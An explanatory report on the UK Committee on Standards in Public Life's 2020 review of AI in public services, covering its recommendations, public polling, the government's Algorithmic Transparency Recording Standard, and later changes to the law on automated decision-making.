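# The UK Committee on Standards in Public Life's 2020 review of artificial intelligence and public standards

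## The Committee, its principles and how it carried out the review

The Committee on Standards in Public Life's *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards* (2020) reviews how British public bodies, and the companies that deliver services for them, can use artificial intelligence (AI) without lowering their ethical standards. The Committee, which advised the Prime Minister, published it on 10 February 2020 with fifteen recommendations. It concluded that the existing ethical principles for public office were adequate for AI and that the country did not need a separate AI regulator. It also found that government was failing to tell the public where it used AI, and that the rules and guidance for AI in public services had serious gaps.

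### The Committee and the Nolan Principles

John Major, then Prime Minister, set up the Committee in October 1994 to look into concerns about the conduct of people in public office and recommend changes. The Cabinet Office sponsored it, and the Prime Minister appointed its chair and members. Some members were politicians nominated by the leaders of the three largest parties in the House of Commons, according to the Institute for Government's *Ethics and Integrity Commission*, an explainer on the body that later replaced the Committee. Lord Evans of Weardale chaired the Committee during the AI review.

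The Committee's terms of reference ruled out investigating individual allegations of misconduct. Ministers and public bodies decided how to respond to its reports, and it could not compel them to act. It could, however, return to an old subject and check whether anyone had followed its advice, as it later did with AI. In 2013 its remit changed when a minister confirmed that "holders of public office" included everyone involved in delivering public services, so the Committee could look at private contractors. This mattered for the AI review because the Committee expected public bodies to buy AI from companies more often than to build it themselves.

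Its best-known work is the Seven Principles of Public Life, usually called the Nolan Principles after its first chair, Lord Nolan. The Committee set them out in its first report, in 1995. In the wording that it reprinted in 2020, they come to this:

- Selflessness: office-holders act solely in the public interest.
- Integrity: they avoid obligations to people who might try to influence them improperly, do not use their position for the gain of themselves, family or friends, and declare and resolve any interests.
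- Objectivity: they decide impartially, fairly and on merit, on the best evidence and without discrimination or bias.
- Accountability: they answer to the public for their decisions and submit to the scrutiny that this requires.
- Openness: they decide in the open, and withhold information only for clear and lawful reasons.
- Honesty: they tell the truth.
- Leadership: they show these principles in their own behaviour and challenge poor behaviour in others.

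The principles apply to ministers, civil servants, councillors, police officers and NHS staff, and equally to private firms that run public services. The Committee described them as binding on anyone who provides a service with public money, but nobody enforces them directly. In the Ethics and Integrity Commission's *The Ethics & Integrity Commission, One Year On*, Stu Sterling, chief executive of the Committee's successor, quotes the writer Robert Barrington as saying that breaching them carries no formal sanction. Any force they have comes from the codes of conduct that public bodies base on them, and a company developing software for a council may never have read such a code.

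The review's terms of reference included whether AI had implications for how the principles are understood and worded. The Committee concluded that they needed no rewriting, and reported that its contributors generally agreed. Public organisations already knew the principles and had built them into their cultures, and the principles already covered the ethical problems of AI. The Committee's earlier thinking also made AI easier to accommodate. In 2013 it had noted that many organisations were shifting from policing personal conduct towards managing risks to standards across the whole organisation, and on that view a new technology is one more risk to manage. In *High standards can help unleash the potential of AI* (2020), published the same day as the report, the Committee said that AI would require no major change in how public bodies govern themselves.

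The Committee was judging its own principles, with help from people it had mostly chosen to consult. Its finding that they still apply to AI is nonetheless easy to believe, if only because they are so general. A duty to decide on merit and on the best evidence holds whether an official uses paper files or a neural network. But that generality also makes the principles little help to an official dealing with a particular system, and the Committee conceded that in some cases it would be unclear how to uphold them in practice. Most of its recommendations are meant to provide that help.

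The Committee found that AI put particular strain on openness, accountability and objectivity. It concluded that government was failing on openness because outsiders could not find out where government was using AI. AI could also weaken accountability by blurring who in an organisation answers for a system and who is responsible for a given decision, and by leaving officials unable to explain that decision. The Committee thought it too early to say how well public bodies were coping with these risks. It called data bias, a flaw in the data a system learns from that leads it to treat some groups unfairly, a serious concern for objectivity. The review left out general worries about privacy because they fell outside the Nolan Principles.

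### What the Committee meant by AI, and how much it found

The Committee did not settle on a definition of AI. It observed that people use the term for anything from routine data analysis to deep neural networks, which are many-layered statistical models. In its *Submission to Lords Communications and Digital Committee Inquiry on Large Language Models* (2023), it said it had used the term just as broadly in the review. The review was mainly concerned with machine learning, meaning systems that find patterns and correlations in past data and apply them to new cases. In one of its examples, from 2017, a machine learning system searched public data for signs that a school might be failing, and Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, began using the technique to decide where to send inspectors. Teachers protested that the tool was unfair and opaque and could make existing biases worse.

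The Committee found few examples of AI in use in the public sector in 2019. Most of the systems it came across were still in development or at the proof-of-concept stage. Health and policing had gone furthest, with tools to identify eye disease and to predict reoffending. The Home Office, the Department for Transport and the judiciary were looking at how AI might make them more efficient. Hampshire County Council was trialling Amazon Echo speakers in the homes of adults receiving social care, to cover the gaps between carers' visits. Contributors to the review blamed the slow pace on a shortage of clean data, and several added that organisations lacked the confidence to go ahead without clear legal and ethical standards.

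The Committee's finding that adoption was "limited" is best read as the informed impression of the people it spoke to. It fits poorly with a report in *The Guardian*, which the Committee also cited, that a third of councils were using algorithms in welfare decisions. The Committee also complained at length that nobody, inside government or out, had a systematic record of where such tools were running, so it had little basis for saying there were few.

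### How the Committee gathered its evidence

The terms of reference gave the Committee four tasks. It had to consider whether existing rules were enough to uphold standards as technology took a larger part in decisions, and examine how public bodies could build standards into developing, buying and deploying the technology. It also had to consider what AI meant for the Nolan Principles and make recommendations.

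The Committee gathered most of its evidence by talking to people. It and its staff held 50 meetings and calls, with people including government technologists, academics, police officers, software companies, the campaign group Big Brother Watch, a doctor from Moorfields Eye Hospital and the Chief Rabbi. It ran three roundtables in London in 2019, one for practitioners and service providers on 23 May and two for academics and policy experts on 29 May and 5 June. It also took written evidence. Its summary of methods gives 19 submissions, while the fuller account later in the report names 20 individuals and organisations that provided submissions "and additional written material". The Committee held no formal public consultation.

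The totals count some contributors more than once. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, met the Committee, sent people to the roundtables and made a written submission. So did the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body on data and AI, and the software company SAS. These witnesses were well informed, but some had a stake in the outcome. The CDEI's own future, for example, was one of the questions under review. Members of the public contributed through one focus group and a survey, and front-line public officials through a second focus group.

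Evidence of this kind is good for showing what worries people who know the field and where officials find the guidance confusing. Staff at the CDEI and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, say they cannot find out which departments use AI, which is close to proof of an openness problem. The evidence is much weaker on how often things go wrong. The Committee's list of methods includes no test or audit of a working system, so the Committee could describe how data bias arises and why it matters but could not measure how much of it there was in British public services.

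### What the public told Deltapoll

The polling company Deltapoll surveyed 2,016 adults in Great Britain between 14 and 17 June 2019. It asked them to think of AI as software that searches millions of data points for patterns and draws a conclusion from them. It then listed six uses and asked how comfortable they would be if government and the public sector made decisions this way. The Committee printed the full results, which are given here in order, starting with the use people were most comfortable with.

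| Use of AI | Comfortable (%) | Uncomfortable (%) | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying fraud in immigration checks | 64 | 26 | +38 |
| Scanning CVs for unqualified applicants | 53 | 33 | +20 |
| Reading medical scans and diagnosing cancer | 53 | 36 | +17 |
| Predicting which petty criminals will commit serious gun or knife crime | 40 | 47 | -7 |
| Devising a care plan for a seven-year-old with special educational needs | 34 | 51 | -17 |
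| Judging whether to release a prisoner, by predicting reoffending | 22 | 67 | -45 |

Deltapoll found that 31% of respondents were confident that government and the public sector would use AI ethically, and 5% were very confident, while 53% were not confident. It then asked what would make people more comfortable with AI.

| Safeguard or assurance | More comfortable (%) | No difference (%) | Less comfortable (%) |
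|---|---|---|---|
| A human operator always has the final say | 69 | 18 | 4 |
| A right of appeal to a human specialist | 66 | 20 | 5 |
| A known accuracy rate of 95% | 54 | 28 | 7 |
| An easy-to-understand explanation of the decision | 51 | 33 | 3 |
| A clear understanding of how the AI works | 51 | 30 | 4 |
| Approval by a government ethics regulator | 36 | 42 | 11 |

With a random sample of this size, the margin of error would be about two percentage points either way. The gap between immigration checks and prisoner release is therefore far too wide to be due to chance. The three-point gap between a human final say and a right of appeal is only weak evidence of a real difference.

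The answers are hard to interpret. The uses differ in who is affected, how much is at stake and which public service is involved, so the survey cannot separate one reason for unease from another. Someone who disliked software judging prisoners, for example, may have feared an unfair refusal or a dangerous release. Respondents also had no details such as how accurate each system was or whether an official would check its output. In the second set of questions, people who were already comfortable with AI could reasonably answer "no difference", so the 42% who gave that answer about a regulator were not all rejecting the idea. Even so, a regulator was the only item on the list that more than one in ten said would make them less comfortable.

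The Committee relied on the 69% figure when it argued that officials should keep control of AI, but it stretched the poll question a little. It wrote that people wanted a human to use "their professional expertise" in making the final judgement. Deltapoll had asked about an operator with the final say and had not mentioned expertise, and an official can have the final say while approving every recommendation unread. The focus groups were broadly consistent with the Committee's argument, since participants found the lack of any human involvement unnerving, but two groups can only suggest why people hold a view and can't show how many share it.

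### The recommendations and the replies

The Committee addressed the first eight of its fifteen recommendations to government, national bodies and regulators. They cover ethical principles and guidance, the legal basis for using AI, discrimination law, a central adviser to regulators, procurement (two recommendations), impact assessments and the disclosure of AI systems. The other seven are for front-line providers, meaning any public or private organisation that delivers a public service. They cover assessing risk at the design stage, diversity, responsibility, monitoring, oversight, appeals and staff training. The second recommendation, though grouped with those for government, is that every public sector organisation should publish a statement on how its AI complies with the law. The Committee used "must" in two of the provider recommendations and "should" in the others, though it had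 no more power to enforce those two than the rest.

In November 2020, before the government had responded to the review, the Committee wrote to regulators to ask how they were adapting to AI, as the Legal Services Board's *Our response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life* records. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life's 2020 Report* (2021) reached Parliament on 19 May 2021, fifteen months after the review. It addressed the first eight recommendations but not the seven for providers, and it did not list which ones the government accepted or refused. In a letter to the minister for AI, Evans (2023) described it as setting out the government's views on some of the recommendations and noting policy developments in line with the review. This makes it hard to hold the government to the response, because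 expressing a view does not commit a department to act.

Evans sent that letter on 11 July 2023, asking what progress the government had made on recommendations one to eight and what it planned for the CDEI. He had written to regulators a week earlier. He enclosed a questionnaire with his letter to departments and public bodies, asking whether they were using AI in decision-making and requesting replies by 15 September. Most replies came between August and December. The government's reply, *Update from DSIT and CCS on recommendations 1-8* (2024), followed in February. In it, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described its broad approach to regulation as still "aligned" with the Committee's recommendations.

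The Committee on Standards in Public Life's *AI and Public Standards* (2024), published on 6 March, summarises what government, regulators and public bodies said they had done. The Committee said it was "not an assessment of the current AI policy framework". A department's own account is decent evidence that it has issued guidance, but poor evidence that officials follow the guidance or that a citizen affected by a decision would notice any change.

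### The Ethics and Integrity Commission

On 13 October 2025 the government replaced the Committee with the Ethics and Integrity Commission. Doug Chalmers, the Committee's last chair, became the first chair of the Commission, which kept the Committee's functions, including the Nolan Principles. According to the Institute for Government, the Commission must also bring together the standards bodies, help public organisations write codes of conduct and report annually to the Prime Minister on standards. The government has promised to answer its reports "in a reasonable timeframe"; some replies to the Committee had taken several years. The Commission's powers differ little from the Committee's. Thomas-Symonds (2025), the minister who announced the launch, told Parliament that it would not be able to open investigations or take complaints. Transparency International UK, an anti-corruption group,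 welcomed the Commission but warned that without a strong legal basis it could be the Committee under another name.

The Ethics and Integrity Commission has not yet made AI a subject of its work. Its first published report, which the Prime Minister had requested, came out in July 2026 and covered lobbying, business appointments and disclosure. Its other work has been on codes of ethical conduct, which a bill before Parliament would require public authorities to adopt, and on a review of whether public ombudsmen could spot systemic failures earlier. The Commission's *Ombudsman Review* shows that this review was still under way in November 2026. When the Commission announced its first annual letter to the Prime Minister, in October, it named local government and lobbying as areas for faster reform. Its lobbying proposals do mention AI, but as a tool. In the Commission's *A trustworthy government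 must embrace openness*, Chalmers called for an "AI-enabled digital platform" to combine a register of lobbyists' activity with departments' records of their meetings.

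## Telling the public where government uses AI

Because it found that government was failing on openness, the Committee made three recommendations about publication. Before a public body uses AI, it should publish a statement of how that AI complies with the law (recommendation 2). Government should consider how to introduce impact assessments, which are structured reviews of the harm a system could do. These assessments should be mandatory and public (recommendation 7). Government should also write guidelines on what public bodies disclose about their AI systems (recommendation 8).

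### What outsiders could find out in 2020

The government published no central audit of its AI, and public bodies rarely volunteered information about their use of it. The Committee on Standards in Public Life found that most public knowledge of these systems came from journalists and academics, who often had to piece it together from Freedom of Information requests, parliamentary questions and badly formatted procurement data. Even staff at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) could not find out everywhere the government was using AI.

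Contributors struggled to get important information about new technologies, particularly in policing and criminal justice. Private suppliers could cite commercial confidentiality to avoid disclosure, and the Freedom of Information Act 2000 did not give the public a right to request information from private providers of public services. In 2018 the Committee had recommended that government consult on changing this for public contracts, and it now said that AI made the change more urgent.

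People working on public sector AI said sensational press coverage made their organisations wary of openness. Policy experts said that when a public body was open, it was often because of the personal commitment of the people on the project. The Committee came across two good examples of openness. The ethics committee of the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner published its minutes in full, including its criticisms of the police, and Moorfields Eye Hospital had a web page of questions and answers about its machine learning work with DeepMind.

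The Committee wanted citizens to be able to find out what a system was for, how officials used it and how it affected people's lives. It did not want public bodies to publish everything. People in its focus groups thought too much information was as unhelpful as too little, and the Committee accepted that releasing source code might be unnecessary or even undesirable.

### Why the Committee turned down a register

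In 2019 the Law Society, which represents solicitors, recommended a national register of algorithms in criminal justice. The CDEI told the Committee that a register might also suit other parts of the public sector, and that it was interested in overseeing one. The Committee decided against the idea, though it wrote that a register could extend beyond criminal justice if it had a sensible threshold. It expected a register to become a huge bureaucratic task as AI spread. Contributors had complained that similar registers, such as those for procurement data, were incomplete and hard to search. The Committee also argued that people who wanted to know about a public body would go to that body's own website.

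That last argument holds only for some people. A patient may well start with the hospital's website, but a journalist or MP who wants to know which departments use software to detect fraud has to check every department. Scattered disclosure does little to help them, and academics and civil society groups were among those who had complained that they could not find information.

Without a register, the Committee had to rely on existing law. Section 19 of the Freedom of Information Act requires every public authority to adopt a publication scheme and release certain information without waiting for a request. The Information Commissioner's Office, which approves the schemes, said they were not necessarily useful for enforcing transparency because it was hard to tell how far public bodies were complying. The Committee thought that expecting public bodies to think about openness would probably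 not change their behaviour, so it proposed guidelines. These would list the features of a system that call for disclosure, such as the use of personal data to make predictions, and explain how to publish the details.

In his foreword, Evans told the Prime Minister that transparency and data bias urgently needed "practical guidance and enforceable regulation". In Recommendation 8, the Committee called for guidance but not regulation. It had written earlier in the same chapter that guidance alone gives public bodies too weak an incentive to change, and it never explained why disclosure should be an exception.

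Recommendation 2 is firmer about timing: the Committee wanted every public body to publish the lawful basis for an AI system before using it. The Law Society had proposed this for algorithms in the criminal justice system, and the Committee extended it to the whole public sector. Legal experts had told the Committee that public bodies often justified new technology by piecing together a flimsy legal basis from several sources. Some contributors were happy for the courts to settle such questions through judicial review, while others objected that much of the relevant law was written before anyone had considered AI. Publishing a statement in advance gives people a chance to object before a system affects anyone, but the Committee did not say how detailed the statement should be or who would check it.

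### Two models of impact assessment

Public bodies already carried out equality impact assessments and data protection impact assessments, and data protection law would require a data protection assessment for almost any AI they used to make decisions. Contributors told the Committee that neither assessment covered all the risks to public standards, and warned against treating the data protection assessment as a substitute for ethical review. Several policy experts wanted a compulsory AI assessment, partly because few public bodies had experience with the technology and officials might overlook risks such as data bias unless they had to answer questions about them.

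The Committee compared two models of impact assessment. Canada's government had made an Algorithmic Impact Assessment mandatory for automated decision systems. Officials complete an electronic questionnaire about the system's social, environmental and human rights effects, the quality of its data and the responsibility humans keep, and software turns their answers into a risk score. The Alan Turing Institute's Stakeholder Impact Assessment, which was part of the British government's guidance on AI, uses open-ended questions. Officials identify the people the system will affect, then consider whether its aims are fair and what it might do to individuals and society. They do this when they define the problem, before the system goes live and afterwards, and they can add their own questions.

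Ofsted's use of machine learning to target inspections illustrates the difference. On the Canadian questionnaire, Ofsted would say whether it had a documented process for testing its data for bias. Under the Turing model, it would have to justify its definition of a failing school, which is harder and closer to what the teachers were complaining about. Ofsted could have an excellent process for testing data and still be predicting the wrong thing. But different departments' answers are hard to compare under the Turing model, and a department that writes its own questions can leave out the awkward ones.

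The Committee set three conditions for an assessment to work:

- It should be mandatory for any machine learning system before deployment, with repeats as the system develops. The Committee had heard that officials too often treated assessments as a formality after approving a project.
- An organisation with a vested interest in using the system should not set the assessment. One expert said that a decentralised approach would let departments "mark their own homework".
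- The public body should publish it, so that people can judge how well the body has managed the risks.

This combines the repeated reviews of the Turing model with the fixed questions of the Canadian one. However, Recommendation 7 is weaker than the argument behind it. In it, the Committee asks government to "consider" how to fit a "mandatory" and "published" AI impact assessment into existing processes, but leaves out the condition about who sets the questions. In its executive summary, the Committee wanted the CDEI to set them. It also suggested merging the AI assessment into the data protection one to save officials a second form, which is hard to reconcile with the contributors' warning.

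### What the government offered

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport gave much the same answer to recommendations 2 and 8 in May 2021. It was working with the CDEI on ways to make the public sector's algorithms more transparent, and would pilot them that year. It did not take up the idea of a legal statement, but it cited an international declaration on AI and human rights that the UK had signed. Under that declaration, states should protect human rights through processes such as impact assessments, "made transparent wherever possible".

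The department offered much less in response to recommendation 7. It pointed to its updated Data Ethics Framework, in which a project team answers a set of questions and uses a simple scoring system to see whether its ethical standards need more work. Government had at least written the questions centrally. But the department classed the framework as non-regulatory guidance, teams scored themselves, and the department did not mention publishing the results in its reply.

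By February 2024, when the government next replied, the promised pilot had become the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template for publishing how and why a public body uses an algorithmic tool. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, by then responsible for the subject, answered Evans's July 2023 letter in its *input to the Committee on Standards in Public Life update on AI* (2024). It described the ATRS as "directly addressing" recommendation 8 and said the standard also included information on relevant impact assessments, "linking to" recommendations 2 and 7. The Committee's summary a month later replaced "linking to" with "in line with".

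That was generous, because a record with information about an impact assessment may show the public only that somebody carried one out and roughly what it found. The Committee had wanted the assessment itself to be published, and to be compulsory for every machine learning system, but neither reply contained a commitment to do that.

### How the ATRS works

The government first published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) in November 2021. After a pilot phase and approval by the government's Data Standards Authority, some public authorities adopted it voluntarily. In February 2024 the government announced that it would require all departments to use the ATRS and that it planned to extend the requirement to the wider public sector over time. Sources differ on when the requirement began. A ministerial answer to Parliament gives February 2024 (Murray, *Public Sector*, 2025),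 while an article on the OECD's AI policy website gives 2025 (*Designing transparency for government AI*). The difference probably reflects a slow start, as the government was still revising its policy on scope and exemptions in December 2024 (Digital Government Hub, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, 2025).

The government's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* defines an "algorithmic tool" broadly, as a product, application or device that uses complex algorithms to deal with a specific problem, whether a department built it or bought it. A tool is in scope if it significantly influences decisions that affect the public, directly or indirectly, or if it interacts directly with the public. This includes a chatbot that answers citizens' questions and software that ranks applications before an official decides on them, but not a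 program that only tidies an internal spreadsheet.

In *Public Sector*, another ministerial answer, Clark (2025) said that the standard is mandatory for government departments, and for arm's-length bodies (public organisations that ministers do not run directly) that provide public or front-line services or deal directly with the public. The government only recommends it for everyone else. Local police forces and councils can therefore choose whether to follow it, although contributors to the 2020 review had found secrecy most worrying in policing.

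Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* explains that the template has two tiers, with a plain-language summary for the public in tier 1 and more detail for experts in tier 2. According to Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published*, departments use the records to explain what technology a tool uses, how they use reliable data to train it and how they manage its risks. In the answer, Murray also listed human oversight and said that suppliers must provide enough information for a record, with exemptions for commercial sensitivity. This partly addresses the Committee's complaint about confidentiality, depending on how freely departments grant the exemptions.

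Departments can also leave tools out for reasons such as national security. UKAuthority's *DSIT sets terms for government transparency in use of AI* described these exemptions as narrow and reported that departments publish a record once a tool is live or in a public pilot.

### One tool against the three requests

The Public Sector Fraud Authority, which helps public bodies tackle fraud, has a tool that drafts fraud risk assessments. The tool uses large language models to write a first draft from a defined set of source documents, according to *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, a catalogue entry on the OECD's website. The authority and outside teams that work with it use the tool. The authority's chief executive, Mark Cheeseman, told MPs in January 2026 that it had published details in line with the government's expectations.

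The record meets most of what the Committee wanted from recommendation 8. Anyone can learn what the tool is for, who uses it and roughly how it works, which in 2019 might well have taken a Freedom of Information request. The standard falls short of recommendation 7 because the authority can complete a record without publishing a full impact assessment or answering questions set by an independent body. It also falls short of recommendation 2. The authority need not publish anything until the tool is live or in a public pilot, so the record cannot serve as a legal statement made in advance.

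It is also an easy case, because describing a tool that drafts documents for officials gives little away to a fraudster. Software that picks out suspicious claims is a harder case. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the House of Commons, pressed officials on it at the same hearing, published as *Government use of data analytics* (2026). Cheeseman told the committee that disclosing every check would give criminals a "guidebook". Emran Mian, DSIT's most senior official, said that departments could withhold details that would help fraudsters, and that each department made that decision itself using DSIT's guidance. Disclosure can help fraudsters, but a department could also use that risk as an excuse to avoid embarrassment, and Mian did not describe any outside check on the decision.

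The committee's chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, then said that the Department for Work and Pensions had withdrawn two fraud detection systems because of concerns about the ATRS, and that some systems of this kind could disadvantage certain groups. If he is right, the prospect of disclosure stopped two doubtful systems, which is a good result for a transparency rule. Cheeseman said he could not speak about the case, so the claim rests on one MP's account.

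### How complete the records are

Departments were slow to start. In a National Audit Office survey published in March 2024, only eight of the 32 organisations said they were "always or usually compliant" with the standard, Computer Weekly reported. A year later, the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) criticised slow progress and said too few departments were reporting. The MPs asked for an update on compliance within six months, according to The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*.

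The number of published records then rose quickly. The government had promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March that year. In May 2026 HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes*, the government's formal reply to the Public Accounts Committee, said that DSIT had done so. Two months earlier, the committee's MPs had complained that only 11 records mentioned fraud, according to Global Government Forum's news report *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* (2026).

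| Date | Published records | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 7 | National Audit Office, in Computer Weekly |
| March 2025 | 33 | Public Accounts Committee, in The Stack |
| July 2025 | Over 70 | Clark |
| January 2026 | About 120 | Mian, to the Public Accounts Committee |
| March 2026 | 125 | Public Accounts Committee, in Global Government Forum |
| May 2026 | Over 130 | HM Treasury |

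In November 2025 Murray told Parliament that there were "over 36" records, about half the number Clark had given four months earlier. The figure was probably out of date, but it was an awkward slip in an answer about transparency.

It is hard to judge compliance from the total number of records without knowing how many tools should have one. Mian was "pretty confident" that the records covered the majority of these tools, but he agreed that the list was incomplete and did not name the departments with gaps. The promise that DSIT kept in 2025 covered only tools that departments had already identified, and it excluded arm's-length bodies. DSIT now asks departments twice a year to look for new tools, which should help, but it still relies on them to find and report their own.

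The Public Accounts Committee recommended in March 2026 that DSIT ensure all government bodies comply with the ATRS, so that the records cover every relevant use of AI. The government agreed and marked the recommendation as "implemented", but also called compliance an "ongoing effort". In its reply, it mentioned no law behind the requirement and no penalty for ignoring it. The ATRS is mandatory under government policy, so a future government could drop it without asking Parliament.

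Outside researchers have been more favourable than the MPs, but also more closely involved in the project. In *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, Arriagada and Garrido (2024) compared schemes in Chile, the European Union and the UK, working with colleagues from each scheme, including the ATRS. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that Estonia has translated and piloted the standard and that the OECD considers it world-leading. The article also invites governments to contact a group of expert centres that is working with DSIT to improve the standard. Both help explain how the ATRS works, but neither is an independent check on whether departments comply.

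### How much credit the review deserves

The dates suggest that the review could have influenced the ATRS. The Committee reported in February 2020, the government promised to pilot "methods to enhance algorithmic transparency" in its National Data Strategy that September, and the standard followed in November 2021. But when the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport answered recommendation 8 in 2021, it quoted the strategy's promise without saying that the review had prompted it. DSIT's phrase "directly addressing" means only that the standard does what the Committee asked, not that the Committee caused it.

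Others had asked for much the same thing. The Law Society had called for its register in 2019, and that year the Bureau of Investigative Journalism published an investigation into government data systems. The Committee drew on both. In the summer of 2020 an algorithm for estimating school exam grades caused a national row, and *Designing transparency for government AI* cites it as an example of why such a standard is necessary, without mentioning the Committee. In November 2020 the CDEI finished its own review of bias in algorithms, which recommended a mandatory transparency obligation for public bodies whose algorithms have a significant influence on significant decisions about individuals. The scope test in the ATRS is much closer to this recommendation than to anything in recommendation 8, and the CDEI also worked with government on the pilot.

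The review probably helped by adding official support for a demand that lawyers, journalists and the CDEI were already making. Evans's 2023 letter also obliged ministers to explain what they had done. But there is no good evidence that the Committee was necessary for the ATRS to exist, and the government went against its advice on one important point.

Anyone can search the records on a single government website, *Algorithmic transparency records*. The Committee had thought this kind of central collection unworkable. Its warning about incomplete registers has proved fair, and DSIT has to work continually to keep this one up to date. But 130 records is not an overwhelming number. Because they are all in one place, MPs could count them, see how few mentioned fraud and ask DSIT's top official what was missing.

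## Responsibility, explanation and bias in decisions made with AI

Someone who learns that a council used AI in their case will probably want to know who is responsible for the decision, why it went the way it did and whether it was fair. The Committee on Standards in Public Life treated responsibility and explanation as matters of accountability, and fairness as a matter of objectivity.

### Who answers for an AI system

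AI can blur the chain of command because a system's output depends on the people who chose it, built it, supplied its data and operated it, and a failure usually has several causes. The Committee held that the senior leaders who adopt a system must answer for it. They are at fault if their staff lack training, if nobody checks the data, or if they approve a system that prevents officials from changing how it makes decisions. Below them, project managers oversee the whole process and assess its effect on different groups, while operators check the input data, look for errors and accept or reject recommendations. In recommendation 11, the Committee asked providers to document who is responsible for what and to ensure that operators can exercise their responsibility "in a meaningful way". Operators need the knowledge and the power to change an outcome, and the Committee thought it unreasonable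 to blame untrained staff for accepting a bad recommendation.

This is a sensible rule because it stops a department from shifting blame to a supplier or a junior official. It works less well when harm takes time to appear, since the leader who approved the system may have moved on by then. The barrister Jacob Turner warned the Committee that as AI takes decisions more independently, it will become harder to link those decisions to a person, which could leave a gap in legal liability. In theory, the law could fill that gap by treating AI as a legal person, as it treats a company, but most of the experts the Committee consulted rejected the idea.

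### How much a person should do

The Committee set out a range of human involvement, from the least to the most:

- Monitoring and evaluation: the system makes the decisions, and officials check how it performs and correct faults.
- Human in the loop: the system works more or less on its own, but an official can see how it weighs different factors and can intervene.
- Human-AI partnership: people and software produce the outcome together, with human control at every stage from design to use.
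- Decision support: the system recommends and a person decides. Software that spots a malignant melanoma, for example, advises a doctor who keeps the final say on diagnosis and treatment.

Senior leaders would choose a level of human involvement to suit the risk. The Committee thought a council might reasonably automate text messages reminding people to pay their council tax, but that it would be wrong to automate parole decisions. Most decisions about housing, benefits or social care lie somewhere between these two clear cases, and the Committee offered no method for deciding how much involvement they need. It did say that officials should keep some involvement in all automated decision-making, a minimum that its poll supported.

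The range from decision support to automation describes how a system is meant to work, which may not match how it is used. An official who has two minutes for each case and cannot see the underlying data may approve everything, and a system meant to support decisions then effectively makes them.

### The rule against fully automated decisions

Lawyers raised the same problem about Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that the UK adapted and kept after Brexit. Article 22 gave people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision had legal or similarly significant effects on them. Even where an exception applied, people could ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

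Some legal experts told the Committee that the word "solely" undermined the protection, because a public body could escape the rule by having someone glance at each output, even someone with no power to change it. They suggested that the rule should cover decisions based "predominantly" on automation, or specify what the human had to do.

The Committee thought the existing law was adequate because guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which courts had to take into account, already ruled out rubber-stamping. According to the ICO, reviewers needed real influence over the decision and the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation, and they had to consider other factors instead of routinely applying it. But the Committee had no evidence on whether organisations followed this guidance.

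Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many who automated parts of recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. These were employers in general, so the finding is only indirect evidence about public services. In its *ADM impact assessment* (2026), the ICO also reported "inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement".

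Parliament has since rewritten the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, which deals with the complaint about a cursory glance. But the Act also removed most of the restriction, and the government's summary of the Act describes the new provisions as "a more permissive framework". Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

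A council that awards hardship grants, for example, may now let software refuse an application with no human involvement if the software uses only income and rent records. If it also uses medical records, which are in the law's "special category" of sensitive data, the council needs either the applicant's explicit consent or both a contractual or legal basis and a substantial public interest. In both cases, the council must tell applicants about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The police have similar rules but can withhold these safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

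Civil Service World's *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform* criticised the bill for making human involvement depend on the type of data, even though a decision's effect matters whatever data is used. This objection is fair, because being refused a hardship grant is just as serious whether the refusal was based on someone's rent record or their health. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, wanted the restriction to cover all significant decisions. It also objected that ministers could redefine central concepts by regulation. The Act lets them specify what counts as meaningful human involvement, subject to Parliament's approval.

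Supporters of the change can reply that a quick automated decision with a right to human review may serve people better than a slow one that an official signs without real scrutiny, but this depends on people using that right. Someone who is ill, busy or unsure of the rules may accept a wrong refusal. The old rule did not rely on them to complain.

The Committee's judgement that the law adequately prevented fully automated decisions no longer holds, because the law now permits most of them. The guidance the Committee relied on is also being revised. The ICO published a draft update, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March and plans a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising published on 13 November, the ICO still described its guidance in this area as "forthcoming".

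### Explanations and black boxes

A "black box" is a system that produces its output in a way people cannot follow. The Committee thought that fears about black boxes might be overstated and that explainability, the extent to which people can understand how a system reached its output, was a realistic goal for public services. Most public bodies would process simple data, such as demographic records. Reuben Binns, then a research fellow at the ICO, told the Committee that a simpler, interpretable model would lose little accuracy on such data. The Committee also heard that public bodies were unlikely to use very complex systems, such as those based on neural networks, in the near future.

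Contributors were more worried that officials and companies would choose not to explain AI decisions than that they would be unable to. Making a system explainable can add to its cost, and suppliers may want to protect trade secrets. Companies told the Committee that they could often make their products more explainable but that public sector buyers rarely asked. Some contributors thought these commercial barriers, or "commercial black box", were a bigger obstacle to explanation than the technology.

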